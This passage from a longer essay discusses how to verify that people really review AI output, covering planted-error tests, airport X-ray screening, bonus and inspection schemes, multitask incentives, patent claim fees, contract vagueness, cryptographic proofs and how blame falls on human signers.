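An experiment in India suggests that how auditors are paid strongly affects what they report. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied factories in Gujarat that had to pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Normally each factory chose its own auditor, and auditors often reported illegal emissions as legal. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that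 a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

An auditor can test whether an AI company's staff really review its models' output by inserting some faulty output and seeing whether they catch it. Checking this is harder than checking pollution, where a second inspector can measure the same chimney, because the auditor cannot repeat a review that may never have happened.

### How planted errors work

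Suppose the engineer's firm takes five sound calculations and puts a known mistake in each, such as a wrong beam length. It mixes them with 95 ordinary drafts and sends her all 100. She knows the firm sometimes does this, but not when or in which files. If she approves a planted error, the software stops the file before it reaches the builders and records a miss. If she corrects the error, the software records a catch.

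The firm requires her to catch at least three of the five. If she catches each error with probability *r*, independently of the others, her chance of catching exactly three is 10*r*³(1 − *r*)², because there are ten ways to choose which three she catches. Adding the chances of catching four and five gives her chance of passing:

10*r*³(1 − *r*)² + 5*r*⁴(1 − *r*) + *r*⁵.

The table shows the results for four reviewers, along with results for a longer test in which they must catch five of ten errors.

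| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Passes with 3 of 5 | Passes with 5 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 40% | 32% | 37% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

With five errors, the test separates a careful reviewer from one who barely looks, but it is much worse at judging people in between. An engineer who checks every second file properly and ignores the rest catches 40% of the errors and passes about a third of the time.

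Natural errors would eventually provide the same information, but more slowly. If 0.5% of drafts contain an error, only five in 1,000 will have one on average. The firm would also need another way to find the errors the engineer missed, since it would otherwise learn about them only when something fails.

The condition for truthful reports determines how large the penalty for failing must be. Engineers who catch one error in ten fail this test 99.1% of the time, and careful engineers fail it 5.8% of the time. Suppose an engineer who skims 100 calculations saves €20,000 of her time. A penalty of about €21,400 for failing would deter her. An engineer who always checks would lose an average of about €12 per calculation, compared with €400 under the weak audit in the earlier example. With ten planted errors, her average loss falls to about €1.

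The firm could also retest everyone who fails. Only about one careful engineer in 300 would fail both tests, while a careless one would still have less than a 2% chance of passing either.

Planted errors can therefore show how well someone reviewed a batch of work, but they cannot prove that she examined a particular file. If the engineer caught all five planted errors in March, she was probably paying attention that month, but she may have been distracted when she signed the calculation for the beam that failed.

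A test also has to count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects every file, or marks something in each one as suspicious, catches every planted error. The test therefore includes the 95 other drafts, but somebody has to confirm that at least a sample of them are sound.

### Airport X-ray screening

Airports have used planted errors for decades. Software called threat image projection adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Whether the screener reports the weapon or misses it, she then sees a message that it was a test. The test does not delay passengers, and the airport gets a record of how often each screener finds the planted images.

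Real weapons are so rare that screeners would get little practice at finding them without planted ones, and people are bad at finding things they seldom see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers of a very accurate AI system may face the same problem, and planted errors could help by making errors less rare.

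Measuring one person reliably takes many planted images. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommended combining results over time and using a large, representative library of threats. If a screener detects 80% of threats, her score on five images has a standard error of 18 percentage points. If she looks at 200 bags an hour for 100 hours a month, and 1% of them contain a planted image, she sees 200 planted images that month and the standard error falls to about 3 points.

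Good results on projected images do not guarantee a secure checkpoint. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock weapons or explosives through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including body searches, while projected images test only the person at the X-ray screen. The US Government Accountability Office also found in 2016 that the agency running the checkpoints had incomplete data on projected images, because some airports had not submitted theirs.

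### Paying people to find planted errors

Judging people by their ordinary results may fail, though a firm might prefer it because those results take no extra work to collect. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) explains why. In its model, a worker decides how much of her work to give to an AI system and how carefully to check the output. Her employer cares more about mistakes than she does, and sees only whether each task succeeds.

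With the numbers from one illustration, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI system at 65%. She gains 14 units more from a success than from a failure, so using the AI system without checking loses her an average of 1.4 units per task. Suppose she is bad at spotting AI errors and gains nothing by looking for them. If doing a task herself takes 1.3 units of effort, she does every task. If it takes 1.5, she hands every task to the AI system and checks none, although this leaves the employer about 2 units worse off per task.

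Huang and colleagues find similar jumps when workers differ slightly in their ability to check. The employer may not notice for a long time that a worker isn't checking, because distinguishing a success rate of 75% from one of 65% with much confidence would take more than 100 tasks. Planted errors would expose the worker almost immediately, since she would catch none of them.

Yin and colleagues, whose proofs show why rewards for accuracy become so expensive as AI improves, propose paying people for the planted errors they catch. The firm makes the AI system's output wrong on a random share *ρ* of tasks. A worker who corrects one of these outputs earns a bonus *b*. She chooses the level of effort *e* at which

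*ρμ*(*b*)*q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*).

Here *μ*(*b*) is the bonus's value to her, *q*′(*e*) is how much a little more effort improves her chance of catching an error, and *c*′(*e*) is how much that extra effort burdens her. The AI system's error rate does not appear, so her effort no longer falls as the system improves.

Suppose 5% of the drafts the engineer receives contain planted errors. A check costs €200 and catches 80% of them, so the bonus for catching one must be at least €200/(0.05 × 0.8), or €5,000. If she checks every draft, she earns the bonus on 4% of them, an average of €200 per draft, which just covers the cost of checking. The bonus stays at €5,000 whether the AI system makes errors in 5% of its drafts or in 0.1%.

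Many firms already test their workers with tasks whose answers are known. These tasks can show whether a worker reviewed the AI system's output only if that output is wrong, because a worker who accepts the answers of a normally working system without checking them will almost always be right.

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on a survey about the 2020 American election and on data about proteins. They used answers that workers had checked to estimate a quantity, such as the share of people who approved of a candidate's post-election messages. For the same precision, the scheme cost about 80% less than three other methods on the survey and about 70% less on the protein data. Part of the saving came from a better choice of which items to check.

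The researchers simulated workers who responded to bonuses as the theory assumes, so the savings show what the scheme could achieve if the theory is right. The theory also assumes that all workers are alike, and that the firm knows how effort affects their costs and accuracy. In a further simulation, the scheme still did better than the alternatives when workers made only 25% to 75% of the effort the firm expected. An experiment with real reviewers would be more convincing.

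### Inspecting only the suspicious cases

A firm can save money by using cheap evidence to decide where to look more closely. *Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, compares this to paying for a second opinion. In its example, a customer pays an AI provider to write code but cannot see whether the provider used its best model or a cheaper one. She can compile the code at almost no cost and, depending on the result, may then hire a programmer to inspect it.

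*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) extends the same model. The customer announces which first results will lead to an inspection and how much she will pay in each case. Sometimes no contract leaves her any gain. Suppose the better model costs the provider €1 more and is worth €2 to her, she learns nothing from the first result, and an inspection costs €1. The better model would create €1 of net value, but she would spend all of it on the inspection.

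Random inspections can reduce the cost of verifying reviews, but only up to a point. Suppose an expert can establish for €3,000 whether our engineer checked a calculation, and the firm pays her only when an inspection confirms that she did. It could inspect 10% of calculations and pay €2,000 each time, or inspect 0.1% and pay €200,000. Either way she earns an average of €200 per calculation, enough to cover her check, but the average cost of inspections falls from €300 to €3. In theory, the firm could always save more by inspecting less often and promising more, so there is no best contract, but in practice nobody would believe the largest promises.

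Saig and colleagues prove that the problem is solved if the customer cannot commit to how often she will inspect, or if the payment after an inspection can never be higher than the payment without one. Under the second restriction, an inspection can only reduce what the engineer earns. If the engineer's fee is €1,000 and she loses all of it when an inspection shows that she did not check, the firm must inspect at least 20% of calculations. That costs €600 per calculation, which is too much if only 1% of drafts contain an error and a check is worth a net €200.

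Logs can make inspections affordable. Suppose the software flags calculations that the engineer approved unusually fast, and it flags 60% of unchecked calculations but only 5% of checked ones. The firm can then inspect one in three flagged calculations. An engineer who skips a check still has a 20% chance of losing her fee, but if everybody checks, inspections cost an average of only €50 per calculation. A log that is too weak to justify a penalty can still help the firm decide whom to inspect, as a colleague's tip can.

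### Testing reviewers without their AI checker

Many reviewers now use a second AI system to check the first. If the engineer's checking software highlights all five planted errors, she can pass the test by clicking on the highlights. The test then measures the engineer and the software together. That may be all the firm needs to know while the software works, but if it misses an error or stops working, the firm also needs to know how well she reviews without it.

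Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, propose testing people both with and without the automated checker. They worry that a better checker gives an organisation less reason to keep its staff in practice. In their simulation, an organisation with a weak checker detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. One with a strong checker detects 99.3% while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first fails. A test run only with the checker on would make the second organisation look much safer.

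These figures come from a model, but there is some evidence of the effect in medicine. Gan and Gan cite an observational study of colonoscopies, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. After hospitals introduced AI assistance, the rate at which doctors found growths when working without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Other changes, such as a different mix of patients, may explain part of the fall.

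Gan and Gan account for false alarms with a standard measure of detection called *d*′. It equals *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Someone who finds 50% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound files has a *d*′ of about 1.64. If they flag files more readily, their hits and false alarms both increase, and their *d*′ may not change.

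If the reviewer and the checker provide independent evidence and the reviewer uses both fully, their squared scores add up to the square of their joint score. In one example, people working alone have a squared score of 2.71 and the checker has 6.25, so together they should reach 8.96, which corresponds to finding 91.1% of errors with a 5% false alarm rate. If a test finds that they detect only 80% at the same false alarm rate, their squared joint score is about 6.2. The shortfall of 2.8 could arise because the reviewer defers too readily to the checker, or because both rely on the same evidence.

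These tests need to be fairly large. With 100 faulty files and 100 sound ones, the standard error of *d*′ is about 0.25 at these detection rates. That is precise enough to distinguish a group that finds half of all errors from one that finds 90%, but not to detect a small decline from one month to the next.

Regulators require regular practice in some other jobs. American nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to stay active, and those who fall short need 40 hours of supervised work before they return. They also take an annual operating test. Gan and Gan suggest that people who check AI output should similarly do a minimum amount of unaided checking and take a periodic test. Supervising the test also prevents reviewers from secretly asking another AI system to find the planted errors.

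### Planted errors that reviewers recognise

Planted errors stop working if people can recognise them. If the firm always changes a beam length, the engineer can learn to compare only the lengths with the drawings, and she will pass every test. She may also notice that planted files arrive on Fridays, or hear about them from a colleague.

The bonus can lose its effect even if she cannot recognise them perfectly. Suppose that, after a quick look, she believes most files each have only a 1% chance of containing a planted error. Checking one of these files then earns her an average of €40 from the €5,000 bonus, but costs €200. The firm would have to raise the bonus to €25,000 for the average gain to match the cost.

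Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that the AI system made and someone later corrected as planted errors. These look natural because they are real mistakes. But if 0.5% of drafts contain an error and reviewers catch 80% of those errors, 1,000 drafts provide only four to reuse. The collection can also become outdated, since a new model may make different mistakes.

If the planted errors come from a collection of corrected mistakes, they will be too easy, because errors that nobody caught never enter the collection. Suppose any careful engineer would catch four errors in five and nobody would catch the fifth. The collection would contain only the errors that engineers catch, so a careful engineer would score 100% on the test while still missing 20% of real errors. The firm could add mistakes that came to light only after a failure, which are rarer but more informative.

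In some kinds of work, it is also hard to say what counts as an error. A wrong beam length is clearly an error, but a competent lawyer may consider a planted weakness in a legal argument acceptable. Several other lawyers should agree that the weakness is a mistake before she can lose money for leaving it in.

### Privacy and cost

Detailed logs show a lot about the people who work with them, including when they take breaks and how fast they read. A rule can limit this, as with the car recorder, which stores a short list of events instead of filming the driver. Where national law requires it, the data investigators retrieve after a crash must leave out the date, the time of day and anything that identifies the driver, and give the timing of each event only in seconds from the crash. An office log could similarly record when a file was opened and approved without storing every keystroke.

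Planted errors involve less surveillance than detailed logs do, because the firm checks only whether the reviewer caught them. But they involve some deception, so employees should know that the tests take place and how the firm will use the results.

Planted errors also take up time. If each one takes €300 of an expert's time to create and €200 of an engineer's time to check, planting five in every 100 drafts costs €2,500, or about €26 for each of the 95 real drafts. When 5% of drafts contain errors, a check is worth a net €1,800, so the extra €26 is trivial. When 0.5% do, a check only just pays for itself before the extra €26 is counted, and the firm would do better to stop both the checks and the tests.

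Small offices have a different problem because each engineer signs few calculations. To be tested once, an engineer who signs 20 a year would have to review five planted ones as well, which is a quarter more work, and she would have a 6% chance of failing even if she were careful. Several firms could share a collection of errors and hold a joint test once a year, but engineers would then know when they were being tested and could pay more attention than usual.

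A firm may also fear that the results will be used against it. If its engineers catch only 40% of planted errors, the owner of a failed beam could demand the results and use them in court, while a firm that never runs the test has nothing to hand over. Regulators who want this evidence will probably have to require the tests, or at least promise that a firm that finds and fixes a problem will be no worse off than one that never looked.

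## How people respond when rules count only provable facts

Once a regulator makes firms record or test something, people have a reason to do more of it, and perhaps to do less work that leaves no record. In the example so far, the engineer decides only whether to check a calculation, but in practice she also decides how heavy to make the beam and how much of her day to spend on paperwork.

Even a rule that counts only the harm can distort these decisions. Suppose a beam failure does €50,000 of harm, and heavier steel would cut the chance of failure from 1% to 0.5%. The steel would prevent €250 of expected harm but cost the building's owner €1,000, so it isn't worth buying. But an engineer who must pay €50,000 for every failure saves an expected €250 by specifying the heavier steel, because the owner pays for it. The owner can prove that a beam failed, but would struggle to prove that a lighter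 one would have held, because competent engineers differ about safety margins.

### Rewarding one task and losing another

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how to pay a worker who has several tasks when her employer can measure only some of them. One example is the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill students for the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing. The critics preferred a fixed salary, and Holmstrom and Milgrom showed under what conditions that would be the better choice.

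Suppose the engineer divides her day between paperwork and thinking about whether designs are sound, and her firm can measure only the paperwork. If she thinks for *t* hours and does paperwork for *r* hours, her day's work is worth €20 × *t* × (4 + *r*). Paperwork makes her thinking more useful but is worthless without it. She is happy to work eight hours for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how she divides them. The firm asks for six hours of thinking and two of paperwork, which are worth €720.

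Now the firm adds a bonus of €10 for each hour of paperwork. An hour of thinking tires her just as much and earns no bonus, so she switches entirely to paperwork. She may even stay for ten hours, in which case the firm pays her €100 more for work that is now worth nothing. A smaller bonus would also draw her away from thinking, so the best bonus is zero.

Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a result of this kind for a builder renovating a house, and it holds even if the builder does not mind risk. The result may explain why homeowners seldom offer a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and easy to prove. A builder in a hurry might neglect details that the contract cannot describe. Commercial buyers, who can specify and monitor quality more easily, often include such bonuses in their contracts.

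The proof holds only if the unmeasured task is essential. That is plausible for AI review, because even perfect notes on a calculation don't protect anyone if no one understood it.

It also assumes that the two tasks compete for the same time and energy. Let *A* be the value of one more hour of paperwork, *B* the value of one more hour of thinking, and *k* the hours of thinking the engineer gives up for each extra hour of paperwork. Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general formula implies that if she does some of both, the firm should reward paperwork only if *A* > *kB*. If *A* is €10, *B* is €40 and *k* is one half, the firm should discourage paperwork, because each extra hour gains €10 but loses €20 worth of thinking.

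But some paperwork helps people think. Writing out how the load travels through a building may make a mistake obvious. If each hour of writing led the engineer to think for an extra quarter of an hour, *k* would be −0.25 and the firm should reward the writing. A rule-maker can reduce the distortion by asking for records that help the reviewer think, or that software keeps without taking any of her time.

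The most doubtful assumption is that people do some useful work without a specific reward for it. In the earlier examples, the engineer skipped the €200 check whenever it did not pay. Such a person would do no thinking on a fixed salary, so a bonus for paperwork could not displace any. Real reviewers seem to vary. Although the conference ban on AI was weakly enforced, most of the reviewers surveyed did not admit to breaking it. In another experiment, however, people tended to accept AI recommendations when nobody rewarded them for verifying.

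Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered changing the job instead of the pay. A firm could give the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another, so that a clerk earns a bonus for complete files while the engineer is paid a fixed salary to judge designs. It could also limit competing activities, for example by letting the engineer approve only four calculations a day, so that she gains less by rushing them.

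### Leaving provable conduct open

Bernheim and Whinston argued in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity* (1998) that when some conduct is unverifiable, it is often best to leave other conduct unspecified in a contract too, even if a court could verify it. Rasmusen explains that a party who would otherwise be vulnerable to opportunism can use the missing term as a threat.

Suppose a building company hires an engineer for a calculation in March and may hire her again in June. The site manager can see how carefully she works but could never prove it. She would make €500 from the June job. If the contract guarantees her that job, she can save €200 by not checking her March calculation, and lose nothing. If the contract leaves June open, skipping the check could lose her €500, so she does the check. A court could easily enforce the guarantee, but giving it would remove the company's only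 response to careless work, which is not hiring her again.

The threat of not rehiring an engineer works only if the company can easily replace her, since otherwise it would hire her again. It also requires someone who sees the conduct that can't be proved and later has a decision to make about her. The site manager and the engineer's supervisor meet that condition, but the building's later owner and the regulator usually do not. A law could therefore state precisely what she owes to outsiders and leave her firm free to decide whom it trusts with the next job. The firm could abuse that freedom, for instance by dropping an engineer who refused to sign an unsafe design.

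*Contracts as Threats* argues for the opposite tactic, specifying more than anybody wants. A firm might require a tedious ten-page form for every calculation but not insist on it while the engineer checks properly. If she becomes careless, the firm can start enforcing the requirement. Like the threat to withhold the June job, this depends on a continuing relationship.

### Limiting submissions by counting

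Patent offices, courts and journals must review work from people they have never seen at work and may never deal with again. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) proposes protecting reviewers from being overwhelmed by AI-assisted submissions by counting features such as pages and patent claims, without judging the submissions' content. Patent claims are the numbered statements in an application that define what the applicant wants to protect.

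Naito starts from a condition that must hold if reviewers are to examine everything properly:

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*.

*V* is the number of submissions in a period, *L* is the reviewer time each one needs, and *C* is the reviewer time available. Suppose a patent office receives 10,000 applications a year that need 20 hours each, and its examiners have 400,000 hours, twice what they need. If the workload grows by 30% a year and the staff does not, it will exceed the available hours after 2.6 years. Doubling the staff would add only another 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate to 15% would extend the original period to about five years, and would keep helping as long as growth stayed low.

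Hiring therefore cannot keep up for long unless the staff also grows by a fixed percentage each year. Naito applies this argument only where errors are serious, no mechanical check can establish whether a submission is correct, people remain accountable, and anyone may submit. It does not cover the engineer's firm, because the firm decides how many AI drafts to produce.

The proposal has a limit on submissions per verified person, a score for how demanding each submission is, and a cap on the hours reviewers work. The score compares each countable feature with its median in a fixed set of past submissions. If *x*ᵢ is a feature divided by its median and *w*ᵢ is its weight, the score is the product

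*S* = max(1, *x*₁)^*w*₁ × max(1, *x*₂)^*w*₂ × …

Suppose the median application has 15 claims, 30 pages and 20 references. An application with 30 claims, 60 pages and 10 references scores 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 if all the weights are 1. The short list of references counts as 1 rather than one half, so applicants cannot use it to offset the extra claims and pages.

Ordinary submissions go straight into the queue. Those that exceed the score threshold or the submitter's allowance must take a slower route, for which Naito sets four requirements:

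1. Nobody judges the content of the submission.
2. The route does not take up more reviewer time as more people use it.
3. The submitter pays in the time of a person whose identity somebody has verified, and not in money.
4. Each submission carries its own cost, so nobody can clear a batch at once.

Naito describes a scheme in which people wait at an office that checks their identity, to show that a single scheme can meet all four. With a base time of two hours, a submission at eight times the threshold would require sixteen hours of waiting. Naito does not recommend this, because it would burden disabled people, people in remote areas and applicants from poor countries. The wait would not stop valuable submissions either. If an application is worth €10,000, the time of the person waiting costs €30 an hour and the score is twice the threshold, the base time would have to exceed 166 hours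 to deter it.

An author can also make errors harder to find by adding true but trivial statements. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) analyses checks that cover only a few of the statements in an AI-generated document. If two of 40 statements are false and a reviewer checks five at random, the document passes about 76% of the time. If two of ten are false, it passes about 22% of the time. A score that penalises length would discourage this padding.

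### Three years, if the score keeps working

Naito simulated 100,000 combinations of assumptions about growth, staffing and the score. With hiring and training alone, the load typically exceeded capacity in year five. The full proposal typically delayed this until year eight, with a median gain of three years.

One of the most influential assumptions is how long the score works before applicants learn to get around it. Naito drew that figure from a range of 5 to 50 years, but had no evidence for the range because nobody has tried the scheme. If the effect fades within about six years, the proposal does better than hiring and training alone in fewer than half of the simulations. Naito concedes that applicants might learn to get around the score in only one or two years. The three years therefore result from the assumed ranges and should not be read as a forecast.

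The limit on submissions is more robust because it slows the growth of *V*, but applicants can respond by putting more into each submission. The score is meant to prevent that, but AI makes it easier to evade. A language model can shorten a specification, the part of a patent application that describes the invention, to fifteen pages while trying to preserve its scope. Combining several features in the score helps for a while, since a shorter text may need denser argument. But Naito admits that applicants may eventually optimise every feature an institution can count. Somebody would then again have to judge the content to assess the remaining differences, such as the depth of an argument.

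The cap on reviewers' hours still holds when the score fails, because it limits the time they actually spend. Cases then wait in a queue or are rationed instead of being reviewed in name only. In the simulation's median case, half of the demand exceeded capacity by year ten even under the full proposal, compared with 82% under hiring and training alone. A visible queue is easier to complain about than a careless approval, but an applicant may wait years for a decision.

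### What applicants did when claims cost more

Patent offices have long charged for countable features of applications. Until March 2008, the European Patent Office (EPO) charged €45 for each claim after the tenth. From April 2008, it charged €200 for each claim after the fifteenth. In a later notice, the European Patent Office (2009) announced a further rise to €500 for each claim after the fiftieth and €12 for each page after the thirty-fifth. The office said the fees would shift more of the cost of examination to applicants and encourage shorter applications.

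The patent law firm Hoffmann Eitle (2008) calculated that the fee for a typical set of 20 claims would rise from €450 to €1,000, and that 50 claims would cost €7,000. It told clients they could reduce the number of claims without losing any content, for example by rewriting several dependent claims as alternatives in a single claim. An examiner may then have just as much to compare with earlier inventions.

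Naito cites a 2025 study by Lefebre, Debackere and Willekens, which found that claim counts fell after the 2008 change but applicants maintained the breadth of their protection. They did this by reducing the depth of their claims, which roughly means including fewer narrow fallback claims beneath the main ones. *Patent Quality and Examination in Europe* (2016) reports the same fall in numbers, but it also reports that independent claims, the ones that stand alone, became longer and presumably more specific. A more specific claim usually covers less, so some applicants may have given up some protection.

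Despite these findings, the fee may have worked. Applicants may have dropped fallback claims they hardly needed, which would have given examiners less to read at little loss to anyone. But they may instead have merged claims, which would have lowered the count without reducing examiners' work. Examiners' hours per application would distinguish these explanations better than the number of claims. The count was not a good measure of protection either. Van Zeebroeck, van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie and Guellec (2009), in *Claiming more*, found that the size of patents partly reflects national drafting styles and institutional changes.

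American patent applicants pay extra for claims after the twentieth, but the charge for length affects very few of them. Crouch (2026), in *The Expanding Patent Document*, uses this difference to explain the steady growth of specifications across 7.6 million applications. Specifications grew from about 3,500 words in the early 1980s to more than 13,000 in 2025, while the average number of claims has fallen since 2005. The lack of an effective price on length may explain more of this growth than any shift of material from claims to specifications, because specifications were growing well before claim numbers peaked and kept growing smoothly afterwards.

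### Choosing the measure before or after the event

Rule-makers can make a measure harder to game by letting someone else choose it later. In *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, Scott and Triantis (2006) describe the choice between precise and vague contract terms as a choice about when to spend money. Precise terms cost more to write but less to apply, as in Kaplow's account of legislation. When the parties use a vague term, they let the court choose which facts to use as a proxy for good performance.

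Suppose a precise rule on reviewing AI drafts costs €500,000 to develop and €1,000 to apply in each dispute, while an open standard costs €50,000 to write and €10,000 per dispute. The standard is cheaper if there are fewer than 50 disputes. If gaming the precise rule also wastes €180,000 of reviewers' time, the threshold rises to 70.

The court also has the advantage of choosing later, when it knows how the beam failed and can look at the facts that matter for that failure. Scott and Triantis add that the parties can make litigation more cost-effective by setting burdens and standards of proof in the contract, which strengthens the case for vague terms. An engineer's contract could require "reasonable review" and make her firm prove that a review was reasonable whenever the software shows an approval within a minute.

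In the model of Corrao and colleagues, drafting costs make contracts coarse, but dispute costs alone do not. Coarse rules are not necessarily vague, although writers often treat the two together. A fee that starts at the sixteenth claim is coarse but precise, and it gives applicants a reason to stop at fifteen. "Reasonable length" is vague and gives them no such target. If AI makes drafting cheaper, regulators may be able to write finer rules, such as a fee that rises gradually with length. This would remove the jump after fifteen claims, but applicants would still know exactly what the office counts.

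Vague terms can also become more precise with use. *Optimally Vague Contracts and the Law*, by Gennaioli and Ponzetto, presents a model in which the best contract is vague even when courts are very imperfect. Each dispute helps build precedents that later contracts can use, though the people in the early disputes bear much of the burden of this learning. As courts decide what counts as "meaningful" review, deployers will learn which evidence satisfies them, and the standard will become easier to follow and to game.

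### Proving the wrong claim

Technical tools can prove some facts about AI systems without anybody's testimony. A company might keep its model secret and still use cryptography to show that a particular program ran. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, argue that such methods can undermine accountability. Before a proof can be applied to a governance problem, researchers have to translate the problem into something a computer can check. Paris and colleagues found systematic fallacies in these translations, which dishonest companies could exploit to gain trust they did not deserve.

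*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a tool that proves an AI agent ran a specific guardrail, a program meant to block harmful behaviour, when it produced a response. The paper warns that this does not prove the agent is safe, since the guardrail may miss some harmful behaviour. A customer who sees a valid proof could easily assume that it does.

Huang and Hooker describe how an insurer could pass a fairness test without changing its decisions. The test uses a partial dependence plot, which charts how a model's average prediction changes with one characteristic, such as age. For each age, the method sets every customer's age to that value, leaves their other details unchanged, and averages the predictions.

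Suppose half of an insurer's customers are 20 with two years of driving experience, and half are 60 with 30 years. The model predicts claims of €1,200 a year for the first group and €600 for the second. The plot also uses predictions for customers aged 20 with 30 years' experience and customers aged 60 with two, though the insurer has no such customers. If somebody alters the model to predict €600 for the former and €1,200 for the latter, the average is €900 at both ages. The plot is then flat, but every real customer gets the same prediction as before.

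Choosing better claims to check can avoid some of these problems. An auditor can compare predictions for real groups of customers, as Huang and Hooker recommend. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examines papers written by AI research agents, suggests checking which run of an experiment produced a reported number, not just whether the number appears somewhere in the files. Its cautious automatic checker could certify 23% of claims with more than 90% precision. People should review the rest, because most of the claims it could not certify were traceable. If a regulator treated every uncertified claim as a failure, researchers would have a reason to report only what the checker could certify.

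### Gaming that leaves no trace

Defenders of provable criteria can reply that people game unprovable ones too, and that outsiders are less likely to notice. A duty to review each insurance claim did not prevent the reported denials at 1.2 seconds apiece. Stanford Law School says the patients received vaguely worded letters and had to appeal before they could dispute the decision. The times made the problem visible, because without them the signatures would have looked like those of doctors who read every file.

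*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for shared technical standards in AI governance, makes a similar case for cryptographic records. These records can make a false claim "provable rather than merely disputable", although, like the hashes in a log, they cannot show that a statement was true when it was made. If a company has committed to a statement that it tested a certain model on 3 March, and evidence later shows that it did not, it can hardly say it meant another model.

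Honest companies may also lose when nobody can verify claims. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that companies that invest heavily in safety cannot reliably distinguish their products from those of companies that only claim to be responsible. Chaudhury, in *From Claim to Check*, examined 61 public claims by 12 creators of AI models and could directly verify only 21% of them from the information released with them. The other claims may well be true, but readers cannot tell them apart from similar claims that a careless company could publish.

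The reply is convincing about disclosure duties and ticked boxes, where false statements are easy to make and rarely discovered. It is weaker against Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of an engineer who does useful work until the firm starts to reward something else. Visible gaming is easier to correct than hidden gaming, but it may also be more common, since everybody can see what to aim at once a measure is published.

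An experiment could help settle which effect is larger. A regulator or a large firm could randomly assign some offices to a rule that counts signatures, times and completed records, and others to a duty of "reasonable review". Researchers would plant errors in both groups' work and keep the results secret from managers, so nobody's pay or liability depended on them. If the first group's records improved while it caught fewer planted errors than the second, the measured tasks would be displacing real review. If it caught at least as many, the case for provable criteria would be much stronger.

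Each group would need about 350 planted errors to distinguish a detection rate of 70% from one of 60% with reasonable confidence, and more if a few engineers accounted for most of the errors. The researchers should also repeat the test, because offices might do well in the first months, while staff still work as before, and get worse once staff learn what the rule counts. Patent offices could run a cheaper version by introducing a fee in some technical fields before others and comparing the hours examiners spend on each application and the breadth of the patents they grant.

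## What is lost when contribution no longer counts

Even if that experiment favoured provable criteria, a rule that ignored who did what would have drawbacks. A signer might be held responsible for a mistake she had no real chance to prevent. Readers might not know which documents to distrust, and an inventor might get no more credit than someone who copied down a machine's idea. Other provable facts can make up for some of these losses.

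### Blame without control

A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. The researcher Madeleine Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for the reverse, where a person with little control over a largely automated system absorbs the blame when it fails. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives the example of *People v. Riad*, a California case in which a driver using Tesla's Autopilot pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter after a fatal crash. Whether this was unfair is debatable, since Tesla told drivers to keep watching the road.

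The case is clearer when our engineer signs 40 AI drafts in a day but has time to check only four. On the earlier figures, the four checked drafts account for €2,000 of expected harm and the 36 unchecked ones for €90,000. The firm set the pace and kept the savings, but she signed all 40 drafts.

People may tend to blame the human in such a team. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments with 1,801 participants in total. Each participant read about a two-member team that had mishandled loans at a bank. The team paired an employee with either another employee or an AI system, and the story did not indicate which of the two had caused the mistake. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 put all of it on the first employee. Some participants imagined being that employee,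 while others judged as onlookers.

| Mistake | Who judged | Employee's share with a human teammate | Employee's share with an AI teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (experiment 1) | The employee | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| Falsified financial information (2) | An onlooker | 51.4 | 64.6 |
| Wrong file numbers (2) | An onlooker | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| Loans too large to repay (3) | The employee | 48.5 | 58.9 |
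| Discrimination (4) | An onlooker | 55.1 | 64.1 |
| Discrimination (4) | The employee | 45.3 | 55.6 |

The employee's share was 7 to 13 points higher with an AI teammate, even when participants were judging themselves. In the second experiment, participants also thought the employee had acted more autonomously than the AI system, and this perception statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect.

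The participants judged invented stories, and the researchers had not preregistered their analyses. The stories also did not say how much control the employee had, so the experiments show what people assume when they lack that information, not that they would blame an employee they knew to be powerless.

A small shift in perceived responsibility may not change penalties either. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (2025), participants judged someone who had followed selfish advice. They assigned the adviser 37.8 out of 100 points of responsibility if the adviser was human and 35.7 if it was an AI system. The person who followed the advice kept most of the responsibility in both cases, and participants punished that person no less for following a human than for following an AI system.

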